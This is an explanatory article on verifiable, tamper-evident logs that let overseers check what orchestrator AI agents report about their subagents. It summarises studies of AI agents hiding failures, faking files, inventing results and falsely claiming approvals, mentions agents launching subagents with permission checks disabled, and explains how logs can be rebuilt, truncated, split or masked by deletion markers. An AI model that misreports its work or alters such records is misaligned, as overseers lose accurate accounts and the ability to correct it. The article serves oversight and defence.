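# Verifiable execution records for checking what orchestrator agents report about their subagents

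## How an orchestrator can misreport what its subagents did

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task among other agents, called subagents, and reports the combined result to an overseer, the person or reviewer who has to judge the work. The overseer usually reads only this report.

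An execution record is a stored account of an agent's inputs, messages, actions and results. It is verifiable if the overseer can check it without relying on what any agent says. Such records matter because an orchestrator can get its subagents' work wrong, or hide part of it, and the overseer may be unable to tell from the report alone.

### What comes back from a subagent

An orchestrator uses a subagent much as it uses any other tool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the arrangement in which current agents cooperate well as one where a prompt goes in and a response comes out, sometimes with files. The harness, which is the software that runs an agent and makes its tool calls, starts the subagent with written instructions. The subagent works out of the orchestrator's sight and sends back a short message when it finishes. *Verify what the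 agent did, not what it said it did*, an item in a practitioner's guide to the coding agent Claude Code, warns that this message is neither the list of changed lines nor the test output. The model that made the decisions also wrote the message, with the same blind spots.

Subagents return short messages because their full transcripts would crowd the orchestrator's working context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session with four subagents in which a routine status check twice pulled one subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into that context. The text stayed there and competed for the model's attention on every later turn. Garg concluded that subagents should return only what the orchestrator still needs and leave out their intermediate work. This is one engineer's account of one incident, but the practice means that an orchestrator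 often reports on work whose evidence it has never seen.

In some systems, a subagent's report is a single word. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a worker agent ends each attempt with a status such as DONE or BLOCKED, and the controlling system cannot observe the work behind it. The worker may report DONE when the job is unfinished, report BLOCKED when nothing is blocking it, misjudge its progress, or declare a feasible job impossible. A separate validator therefore checks each DONE against correctness criteria.

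The overseer is one step further from the subagents' work than the orchestrator is, and reading all of that work soon becomes impractical. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A grader tested the proofs the agents submitted, so a helper's false claim of success would soon be caught, but most delegated work has no such grader.

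### Forty modules, one report

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to test a payments program before release. The program has 40 modules, and the orchestrator assigns one subagent to each. Thirty-six tests pass, the tests of modules 7, 19 and 31 fail, and subagent 26 never finishes. The orchestrator reports that all 40 modules passed, and the overseer approves the release.

An overseer can be misled about what subagents did in three ways. First, the record can be wrong. If subagent 7 keeps its own log and records a pass after its test fails, every later reader, including the orchestrator, starts from a false entry. Second, the orchestrator's report can differ from the record. The log might show three failures and one missing result, while the orchestrator writes that everything passed. Third, the overseer can misunderstand an accurate report. An orchestrator could truthfully write that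 it "launched tests for all 40 modules and confirmed 36", and a hurried overseer could still approve the release without noticing that four were unconfirmed. Where orchestrators report to other orchestrators, each layer adds another report that can omit details. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other two. For example, preserving a log perfectly does not correct a false entry in it.

An orchestrator can misreport by omitting, altering or inventing results. One that writes "36 modules passed" and nothing else omits four outcomes. The report in the example instead alters three results, turning the failures of modules 7, 19 and 31 into passes, and invents one for module 26, whose subagent never produced a result. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for research by teams of agents, an orchestrator that runs out of time collects the available reports and returns its supported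 findings with a statement of the gaps. Under the same rule, the orchestrator in the example would have reported module 26 to the overseer as an open item instead of inventing a result.

The overseer can't tell from any of this why the report is wrong. The orchestrator may have missed three failure messages among 40 and filled in the likely outcome, or it may have noticed the failures and knowingly misreported them. The messages it received and the report it wrote would be the same in both cases. It may also have believed a subagent's false claim and repeated it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that hold private information. These include never re-checking another agent's claim and treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence itself.

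A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the motive for a misleading report. According to the news site Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol frequently played down or left out cheating in its summaries for users while calling it cheating in its own reasoning. But reasoning text is not dependable evidence either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. It is easier to establish whether a report matches the events than to establish the motive, and that is enough for the release decision.

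### Evidence that agents misreport

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents admit failure to the people who give them work. The name comes from research on human organisations, where subordinates hide bad news from superiors. The definition compares an agent's trajectory τ, the true history of its actions and observations, with its final report R. A function Φ scores either one against the goal g, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

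Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

which means that the report describes a success and the history contains a failure. In the payments example the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The formula has no term for intent, so it catches mistakes as well as lies.

The researchers built 200 tasks in eight scenarios, in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and put an obstacle in the way of each. The tasks came in five types:

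- The agent must answer from an attached file, but every file-reading tool is broken.
- The file opens, but its content is incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant.
- The requested file is unreadable, and a readable decoy with a similar name sits in the same folder.
- The agent must download a document and then use it, but has no download tool.
- The agent must do the same with a document that does not exist.

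No instruction encouraged the agents to lie. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted an agent as honest if it disclosed the problem or left any hint that its material was synthetic. In the table, which gives percentages, "hid failure" means the agent did not report the problem. "Used decoy" means it answered from the decoy file without disclosing the switch, and "faked file" means it wrote the missing document itself and passed it off as the download.

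| Model | Broken reader: hid failure | Unhelpful file: hid failure | Decoy: used decoy | No download tool: hid failure | No download tool: faked file | No such document: hid failure | No such document: faked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 35.0 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 35.0 |
| Deepseek-v3.1 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Deepseek-v3.1-terminus | 72.5 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
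| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 35.0 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.0 | 72.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 70.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-k2 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 92.5 | 42.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 67.5 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
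| GLM-4.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 25.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| Average | 62.5 | 76.4 | 53.6 | 72.1 | 22.3 | 60.7 | 45.0 |

The execution logs often recorded the failure explicitly. In one case an agent's log read "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose. Guo and colleagues suggest that this can happen without any aim to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and because a tool error reaches the model as one more line of text that it can easily miss.

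Every task had a built-in obstacle, so these rates measure how often agents hide a failure, not how often they fail. GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, though the researchers attribute its rates of zero to OpenAI's specific work against deception. All 11 models are now old.

The follow-up experiments, on three of the more deceptive models, will probably stay relevant longer. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format cut the rate of hidden failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for Deepseek-v3.1-terminus, with smaller falls for Kimi-k2 and GLM-4.5. This matters because an orchestrator that needs 40 results in the same format will naturally ask each subagent for a one-word verdict. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report anomalies also helped, but the three models still misreported in 25%, 50% and 30% of cases. Even at the lowest of these rates, if each of the three failing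 subagents in the payments example hid its failure independently of the others, at least one failure would be hidden from the orchestrator in 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of runs.

Newer models report their work more honestly on some measures. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the agency Digital Applied's reading of an earlier Anthropic system card, cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

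Agents still report tasks as complete when they aren't. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared agents' completion reports with the actual state of the system they worked on. Accepting the reports without checking them led to false completions in 21 of 56 runs when the system was healthy and 37 of 56 when it had faults. Checking the system's state at the moment of the report reduced these to 1 and 0, respectively.

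Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use, though the rates are less certain. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 235 unfaithful claims, 69.3% of its collection, as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. In 56 of the claims, the agent had inferred that its work succeeded from a check that was too narrow to show it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, found false accounts of the agent's own actions in 679 of them (10.3%). One user discovered that an agent had reported a job done without updating one of the 15 files. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of tasks, since people post about failures more than successes. *measuring coding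 agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of real sessions, which is closer to a base rate.

Almost all of this evidence concerns agents reporting to users about their own work. The findings apply to orchestrators too, but they do not measure how accurately an orchestrator relays what its subagents did. The closest cases come from *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, in which some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their changes. Anthropic also found very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 launching subagents with permission checks disabled, but these concern how an orchestrator starts its subagents, not what it reports about them.

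### Hashes, signatures and trust boundaries

Most proposals for verifiable records rest on two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from any data. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces 256 bits from either a one-line test result or a million-line log. If someone changes "module 7: FAIL" to "module 7: PASS", the hash changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. An overseer who holds the original hash can therefore detect the edit. This check fails if the orchestrator supplies both the log and the hash, because it could have edited the log and computed a new hash.

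A digital signature deals with part of that problem. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a value from the data, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those data. This check establishes where the data came from and that they haven't been altered, but not that they are true. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that a lying agent can sign a false statement with its own key.

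A signature's value therefore depends on who holds the key. The trust boundary separates the components the overseer has to trust from those it doesn't. If the orchestrator can use the signing key or write to the log, it is inside the boundary and the signature adds little. Ghosh puts every agent outside the boundary. A separate signer holds all the keys and keeps a log that no agent can write to, and a claim that rests only on an agent's own report never counts as proven. The overseer still has to trust the signer, but the signer is a smaller and, one hopes, simpler component than the orchestrator.

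### What a useful record needs

For the overseer of the payments test, a record would need five properties.

- It is unchanged since the moment of writing. Hashes and signatures serve this property best, provided that the orchestrator controls neither the reference hash nor the key.
- It is complete. Forty assignments need 40 entries, including one that marks subagent 26 as unfinished, and each test needs all of its runs. In a benchmark of 712 false messages, Ghosh's protocol wrongly accepted 10, all of the same kind: a test suite had passed, the code had changed, the suite had then failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. The evidence was genuine and out of date.
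- It is true to events. The entry for module 7 has to come from the test run itself and not from subagent 7's description of it, which is the argument for recording outside the harness.
- It is attributable to one subagent. If all 40 share an identity, an orchestrator can present module 8's pass as module 7's, and every signature will still check out.
- It is readable. The overseer has to be able to find modules 7, 19, 26 and 31 among 40 transcripts in the time available before the release.

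## Signed and hash-chained logs

A hash chain gives each log entry a hash that also depends on every entry before it, so the hashes can be computed as the log is written and can show where it has been changed. A single hash of the whole log can be computed only once the log is complete, and it shows whether anything has changed but not where.

### How a hash chain works

Suppose the log of the payments run has one entry per module, in the order in which the tests end. Entry 17 records that module 7 failed. Entry 40, which the harness writes when time runs out, marks subagent 26 as unfinished. As each entry arrives, the logging program computes

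hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function, the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The value h₁ depends on entry 1, h₂ on entries 1 and 2, and h₄₀ on the whole log, so a signature on h₄₀ covers all 40 entries.

To check the log, the overseer recomputes the values from h₀ onwards, compares them with the stored ones and verifies the signature. If someone changes entry 17 from "failed" to "passed", the recomputed h₁₇ no longer matches the stored value. Each value is used to compute the next, so the check fails at every entry from 17 to 40, while entries 1 to 16 still pass. The editor could also overwrite the stored h₁₇, but then the first mismatch moves to entry 18. Replacing all the stored values from 17 onwards changes h₄₀, which then needs a new signature.

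The check also depends on everyone hashing exactly the same bytes. Programs can write the same record with its fields in different orders, and each version has a different hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, therefore requires a single canonical form. Joining entries end to end creates a different problem, since "ab" followed by "c" gives the same text as "a" followed by "bc". Dapr, an open-source system for running distributed applications, avoids this by putting each event's length in front of it (Dapr, *Workflow history signing*).

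### Rebuilt and shortened logs

If the log is unsigned, or if the editor holds the signing key, the editor can change entry 17, recompute h₁₇ to h₄₀, sign the result if necessary, and hand over a log that passes every check. Deleting entries works the same way. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) gives the example of a log's owner who removes one embarrassing day and re-seals the chain, leaving the file internally consistent.

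Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the first 39 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. Someone can remove subagent 26 from the log by deleting entry 40, without recomputing any hashes. If the only signature is on h₄₀, it won't match the shortened log. But a logger that signs after every entry, so that a crash doesn't leave the log unsigned, has also signed h₃₉, and that signature will match.

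Sharif's format calls for a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash over the whole session. A log without one is suspicious, but a crash can also prevent the closing record from being written. An editor who has the key can also write a new closing record after entry 39. The classical repairs all rely on something that the editor can't control.

### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked how to prove when a document existed if the timestamping service itself might cheat. In their scheme a client sends the service only the document's hash, yₙ. In reply to the nth request, the service signs a certificate

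Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

which contains the request's number, the time, the client's identity, the hash and some linking information. The linking information comes from the previous certificate:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Once the next request arrives, the service also tells the client who made it.

Suppose the harness submits h₄₀ at 14:00, and that evening the operator and the service conspire to replace entry 17. This changes h₄₀, so they need a 14:00 certificate for the new value. But the client whose request came next already holds a certificate containing the original value, and the overseer can ask to see it. They also cannot date a document forward, because its certificate would have to include requests the service has not yet received.

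The conspirators could still invent a chain of clients so long that the overseer gives up checking it. Publishing the chain's current hash makes that much harder. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and shows a hash from its chain printed in the New York Times, so a forger would have to match a value that thousands of people have on paper.

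Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version with no central service. A random-looking but repeatable procedure uses the document's hash to choose k clients, who must all sign it together with the time. A forger needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the clients would cheat, finding such a document takes (1/ε)ᵏ attempts on average. With half of the clients dishonest and k = 60, that is about a billion billion attempts.

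Both versions show that the log existed by 14:00, but not that it was unaltered, so an orchestrator that rewrote entry 17 at 13:55 would still receive a valid timestamp.

### Keys that an intruder cannot recover

Forward-secure logging protects entries in the interval before a timestamp. The logger changes its key after every entry and destroys the old one, so that someone who breaks in later cannot forge what came before. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee, who worked on the problem in 1997, with first defining this property for logs. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined it with a hash chain. Leaving out the encryption that hides the entries' contents, the steps in the conference version, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, are these:

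1. Before the run, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A₀.
2. For entry i, the logging machine computes the chain value Yᵢ and a code Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ). A MAC, or message authentication code, works like a signature except that the same secret key both makes and checks it.
3. The machine computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.
4. At the end it writes a closing entry and erases the last key.

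The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀ and check every code. An intruder who takes over after entry 20 finds only A₂₁. Because the hash function is one-way, the intruder cannot recover A₁₇ or compute a valid code for an altered entry 17.

Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses. The first is truncation, in which the intruder deletes entries 17 to 20 and presents the first 16 as the whole log. The trusted machine cannot detect this unless it knows how many entries there should be. However, without A₁₇, nobody can add a valid entry or closing record after the cut. An overseer who insists on a closing record will therefore notice that it is missing, but may assume a crash was the cause.

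The second weakness arises when someone checks only the last code. The intruder changes entry 17, recomputes the chain values, and uses the stolen key to make valid codes for entries 21 to 40. The codes for entries 17 to 20 are now wrong, but the code for entry 40 is valid. If the overseer asks the trusted machine to check only that one, the forged log passes. The trusted machine detects the attack when it receives the full log and checks every code.

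Ma and Tsudik's repair combines each new signature into a single aggregate signature and erases the individual ones. The aggregate verifies only if every entry is present. To shorten the log undetected, an intruder would need an earlier aggregate, which the logger has overwritten. The repair works as long as nobody kept a copy of that earlier aggregate. However, the overseer has to verify the whole log to check a single entry.

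These schemes do not protect entries written after the break-in, when, as Schneier and Kelsey put it, the machine will record whatever the attacker wants. The schemes assume that the logger is uncompromised at the start, so they work better against an orchestrator that tries to cover up a failure after the fact than against one that controls the logger from the beginning. An orchestrator that can read A₁₇ before the logger erases it can save a copy and use it to rewrite entry 17 at any later time.

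Schneier and Kelsey also note that a machine with a constant, reliable connection doesn't need their scheme, since it can send every entry to the trusted machine immediately. Many agents are online for their whole run, so for them forward security mainly protects entries waiting to be sent.

### Timestamps from an outside service

An organisation that doesn't want to send its logs elsewhere can send hashes instead. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard way to do this. The harness sends h₄₀ and a random number to a timestamping authority, which never sees the log itself. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs everything and sends it back. The harness then checks that the reply contains the hash and random number it sent.

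The resulting token proves that the hash existed before the stated time. If the harness requests a token after every tenth entry, a forger can change entry 17 undetected only before the token for h₂₀ arrives. Any later change would produce a different h₂₀, and an honest authority won't backdate a token for it.

Unlike Haber and Stornetta's linking, this protocol relies on the authority being honest and keeping its key safe. Adams and colleagues warn that if someone steals the key, no token signed with it can be trusted. They suggest that a record of all issued tokens, or a second token from another authority, could help distinguish genuine tokens from forged ones.

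Because the authority doesn't see the log's content, an operator could also obtain tokens for two versions of the log at 14:00, one with three failures and one with none, and later show the overseer only the second. Both tokens would be genuine, so exposing the deception requires a public list of what the operator submitted. Transparency logs and their witnesses are meant to provide that list.

### Who holds the signing key

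The table shows what a valid signature on the entry for module 7 proves under each possible key holder.

| Key holder | What a valid signature proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 7 | Subagent 7, or someone with its key, approved this result | Subagent 7 reported a pass after a failure |
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator approved this version of the log | The orchestrator changed or dropped the result before signing |
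| Harness | The harness recorded this result | The harness copied a false message, or its operator altered the entry before signing |
| Separate service | The service received exactly this entry | The entry was already false when it arrived |

Signing each subagent's results with its own key limits what a dishonest orchestrator can misreport. If subagent 7 signs "module 7: FAIL", the orchestrator can leave that result out, but it cannot turn it into a pass. This protection disappears if the orchestrator issues the keys itself or can read the files that contain them. The orchestrator's own signature does not prevent misreporting, but it makes the operator accountable for the log, because the operator cannot easily deny later that its orchestrator delivered it.

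The harness is a better place for the signing key because it makes the tool calls and receives the results directly. But coding agents often run commands on the same machine as their harness, and an agent that finds the key can sign records as the harness. A customer outside the company must also trust the operator, who controls the harness and can make it sign anything.

A separate service can also hold the key, as in Ghosh's protocol. AGTP-LOG, a May 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, gives the key to the platform that governs the agents and runs the log. Outside witnesses could check the platform's conduct, but the draft leaves the detailed rules for them to a later version.

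A false record can carry a valid signature, no matter who holds the key. If the test of module 7 fails and subagent 7 reports a pass, the subagent, the harness and an outside service can all validly sign the false result. In one experiment, a hash chain of false records verified without error. The overseer can use the signature to determine whom to hold responsible, but needs evidence such as the test program's exit code to detect the lie.

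### Products in late 2026

Halo-record, a small open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, runs inside an agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line includes the hash of the previous line. Zorz reports that anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. The package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw inputs.

As already described, whoever holds the file can rebuild the basic chain. Halo-record addresses this with a witness outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has a count of 40 records and the operator delivers 39, the overseer knows that one is missing. A customer gains nothing from a witness that the vendor runs. Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness, and says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers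 trying out the package.

Dapr added signed histories as an optional feature in version 1.18, announced in June (Dapr, 2026). *Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Dapr, presents the feature as a way to prove what agents did, whereas ordinary logs have to be trusted. Dapr's documentation still describes the feature as a preview that is off by default.

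In Dapr, a helper process called a sidecar runs next to the application and holds the signing key. After each step of a workflow, the sidecar hashes the new events, joins that hash to the hash of the previous signature, and signs the result. It checks the full chain every time it loads the workflow. If the check fails while the workflow is running, Dapr stops the workflow, marks it as failed and keeps the altered history for investigators.

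Dapr's handling of delegated work is the most useful part for an orchestrator. When a child workflow runs under a separate identity, it returns a signed statement that contains the identity of the parent workflow, the task, a hash of the input and output, and the final status. The parent's sidecar rejects the result if any of these don't match. If the payments run used these checks, nobody could pass off module 8's result as module 7's.

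These checks protect against tampering with stored or returned results, but not against application code that returns "passed" for a failed test, because the sidecar will sign that too. None of the checks that Dapr documents compares the history with a copy held elsewhere, so an attacker who restored the entire store to an earlier state would probably leave a chain that still passes verification.

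Routine administration can also remove the protection. Dapr stops signing without warning if an administrator turns off the encrypted connections that supply the sidecar's identity. The root certificate behind the signatures lasts one year by default, and replacing it with one based on a new key makes older chains unverifiable. An overseer who reopens the payments run after 14 months could therefore find that an intact log fails verification.

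### Draft standards

In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues noted that no IETF standard existed for verifiable records that work across different vendors' agents. Several competing drafts now propose one. The same team's *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common data format for sessions and messages. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) puts a hash-chained log, a signature over the chain and a checking script into one archive. The script makes verification easy, but someone who forges a log can also supply a script that approves it, so a cautious overseer would run an independent copy.

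Sharif's draft, dated August 2026, deals most directly with delegation. Agents that work in parallel each get their own chain, and the orchestrator's log points to them, so the payments run would produce 41 chains. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the logger must write a record before each delegation. Forty such records would exist before the first result came in, and comparing them with the results would show that the one for module 26 was missing.

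The draft is weaker on who writes the log. It makes signatures optional and lets an agent record its own actions at the two lowest of its five trust levels. It recommends an independent recorder with its own key for the three higher levels, but its instructions for checking signatures refer only to the agent's key. Records contain hashes of inputs and outputs rather than the data, so an overseer who wants to see why module 7 failed needs a separate copy of the test output.

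Its rule for deleting personal data could also be used to hide a failure. The logger replaces a deleted record with a marker that preserves the original's hash, so the chain still passes its check. The marker's outcome field must read "success". An operator could therefore delete the record of module 7's failure on privacy grounds, and a program that only counted outcomes would count the marker as a pass.

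All of these proposals are individual drafts, and IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes an overall design that other formats could fit into. A 2026 IETF meeting request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, sets aside 45 minutes to discuss a charter for a working group on the subject.

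## Transparency logs and outside witnesses

An operator with timestamps for two versions of a log can show each reader whichever version the operator prefers, because no outsider sees both. A transparency log makes this harder. It is an append-only log whose operator can prove to outsiders that the log contains a given entry and that no earlier entries have changed. The best-known transparency logs hold website certificates, and several designs for agent logs copy them closely.

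### Why web certificates have public logs

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site's name. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that in 2011 someone hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The owners of the affected names had no list they could check for these certificates.

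The attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, which provides that list. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, also known as RFC 9162, describe the process:

1. An authority submits each new certificate to one or more public logs.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp as evidence of the submission.
3. The website presents the timestamp along with its certificate, and browsers can refuse a certificate that has none.
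4. Site owners, or services that work for them, read the new entries and look for certificates they never requested.

Many browsers now require timestamps from at least two logs, but the process does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. The domain owner finds out afterwards and can then ask the authority to revoke it. A log of agents' actions also cannot stop an orchestrator from reporting a false pass, but it can preserve the evidence needed to expose one.

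RFC 9162 is an experimental specification, and web certificate logs also use other designs. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists production logs of a newer type called static-ct. All of these designs use the same kind of hash tree.

### Building a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many entries into a single hash, the root, in such a way that a reader can check one entry against the root without having the others. RFC 9162 uses two rules:

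leaf = SHA256(0x00 || entry)

node = SHA256(0x01 || left || right)

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, a forger could present the two hashes beneath a node as a single entry and get the same root from a shorter list of meaningless entries.

In the payments log, the 40 entries give 40 leaves. Entries 1 and 2 combine into one node, entries 3 and 4 into another, and so on, which makes 20 nodes. These pair up into 10 nodes of four entries each, and then into five nodes of eight. Five is an odd number, so the specification needs a rule for uneven trees: the left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of entries. Here that is 32. Four of the five nodes therefore merge into one that covers entries 1 to 32, and the fifth joins it at the top:

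root = SHA256(0x01 || h₁₋₃₂ || h₃₃₋₄₀)

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries to create a checkpoint. If someone changes entry 17, which records the failure of module 7, its leaf changes and so do all six nodes above it, including the root.

### Inclusion proofs

Suppose the overseer has entry 17 and a checkpoint for the whole log, and wants to check whether the log contains that entry. The overseer computes the leaf hash for entry 17, and the operator supplies six more hashes. The overseer combines the leaf hash with the first of these, then combines each result with the next hash.

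| Step | Entries covered by the hash supplied | Entries covered by the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17–18 |
| 2 | 19–20 | 17–20 |
| 3 | 21–24 | 17–24 |
| 4 | 25–32 | 17–32 |
| 5 | 1–16 | 1–32 |
| 6 | 33–40 | 1–40 |

In step 5 the supplied hash goes on the left, because it covers earlier entries. If the final result equals the root in the checkpoint, the log contains entry 17 exactly as it appears in the overseer's copy. An operator who wanted to pass off "module 7: PASS" as entry 17 would have to find different data with the same hash.

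Six 32-byte hashes take up 192 bytes. Entries 33 to 40 need only four hashes because they are closer to the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the longest proof, so a log of 10 million entries needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. With a hash chain, checking entry 17 against h₄₀ requires every entry from 17 to 40.

The difference matters most for large logs. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced a tree that RFC 9162 follows in all but minor details. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving the presence of one random event among 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, and their prototype did it with 3 KB. The prototype logged 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures. Such proofs are practical to attach to agents' messages. Ghosh does so,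 and a typical message takes about a millisecond to check.

### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in one snapshot of the log. An operator could sign a checkpoint in which entry 17 is a failure and, an hour later, sign another in which it is a pass. Both would support valid inclusion proofs. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that the later log extends the earlier one without changing its entries.

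Say the overseer saved a checkpoint when the log had 20 entries and now receives the one for 40. The operator supplies five hashes, which cover entries 1–16, 17–20, 21–24, 25–32 and 33–40. The overseer uses them twice:

- Combining the hashes for 1–16 and 17–20 must give the old root.
- Combining all five must give the new root.

If the hashes reproduce both the old root and the new one, the first 20 entries are identical in the two logs. If the operator changed entry 17 after the old root was computed, the hash for entries 17–20 that reproduces the old root will not reproduce the new one. The overseer can run this check without seeing any entries, and it takes at most 25 hashes even with 10 million entries.

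The check assumes that someone has kept the old checkpoint. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme trusted the logger until an intruder broke in, whereas Crosby and Wallach treat the logger as untrusted from the start and rely on auditors to detect tampering. An operator who knows that nobody will examine a checkpoint can tamper with the entries it covers, so whoever adds an entry must send the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately.

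An operator can also hide entry 40 by continuing to hand out the checkpoint for 39 entries, which passes every consistency check because it is a genuine earlier state of the log. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes the same gap in a service for looking up encryption keys, whose first version didn't check how old a checkpoint was. The simplest fix, in Valsorda's view, is to check the time on signatures that outside parties add to the checkpoint.

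### Split views and witnesses

An operator can also keep two complete logs and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. The company's own reviewers see a log with three failures and an unfinished test, while the customer sees one with 40 passes. Each log has its own checkpoints, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs are valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't detect split views and that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

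Readers who compare checkpoints can expose the fraud immediately, because two checkpoints with the operator's signature, the same number of entries and different roots are proof of misconduct that anyone can verify. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass checkpoints among themselves, which is called gossip, or that the operator publish each checkpoint where everyone will see the same one. Gossip suits the payments example poorly because the customer and the company's reviewers may have no contact except through the operator.

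Witnesses do the comparing on the readers' behalf. A witness is an independent party that countersigns checkpoints, as follows:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last one that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and, if it is valid, signs the new checkpoint and adds the time.
3. The witness stores the new checkpoint and can forget the old one.
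4. Readers accept a checkpoint only if it has enough witness signatures.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses do not check what the entries contain, so a witness would countersign a log full of false test results as readily as an accurate one. Witnessing therefore takes few resources, and a witness can serve a log whose contents it has no right to read. Valsorda's keyserver requires signatures from any two of three witnesses, which adds less than a second to each update.

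A witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, according to a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, another transparency-log project. A second message on the list considers readers and monitors who rely on entirely different witnesses. The operator could then show each group its own tree without anyone noticing.

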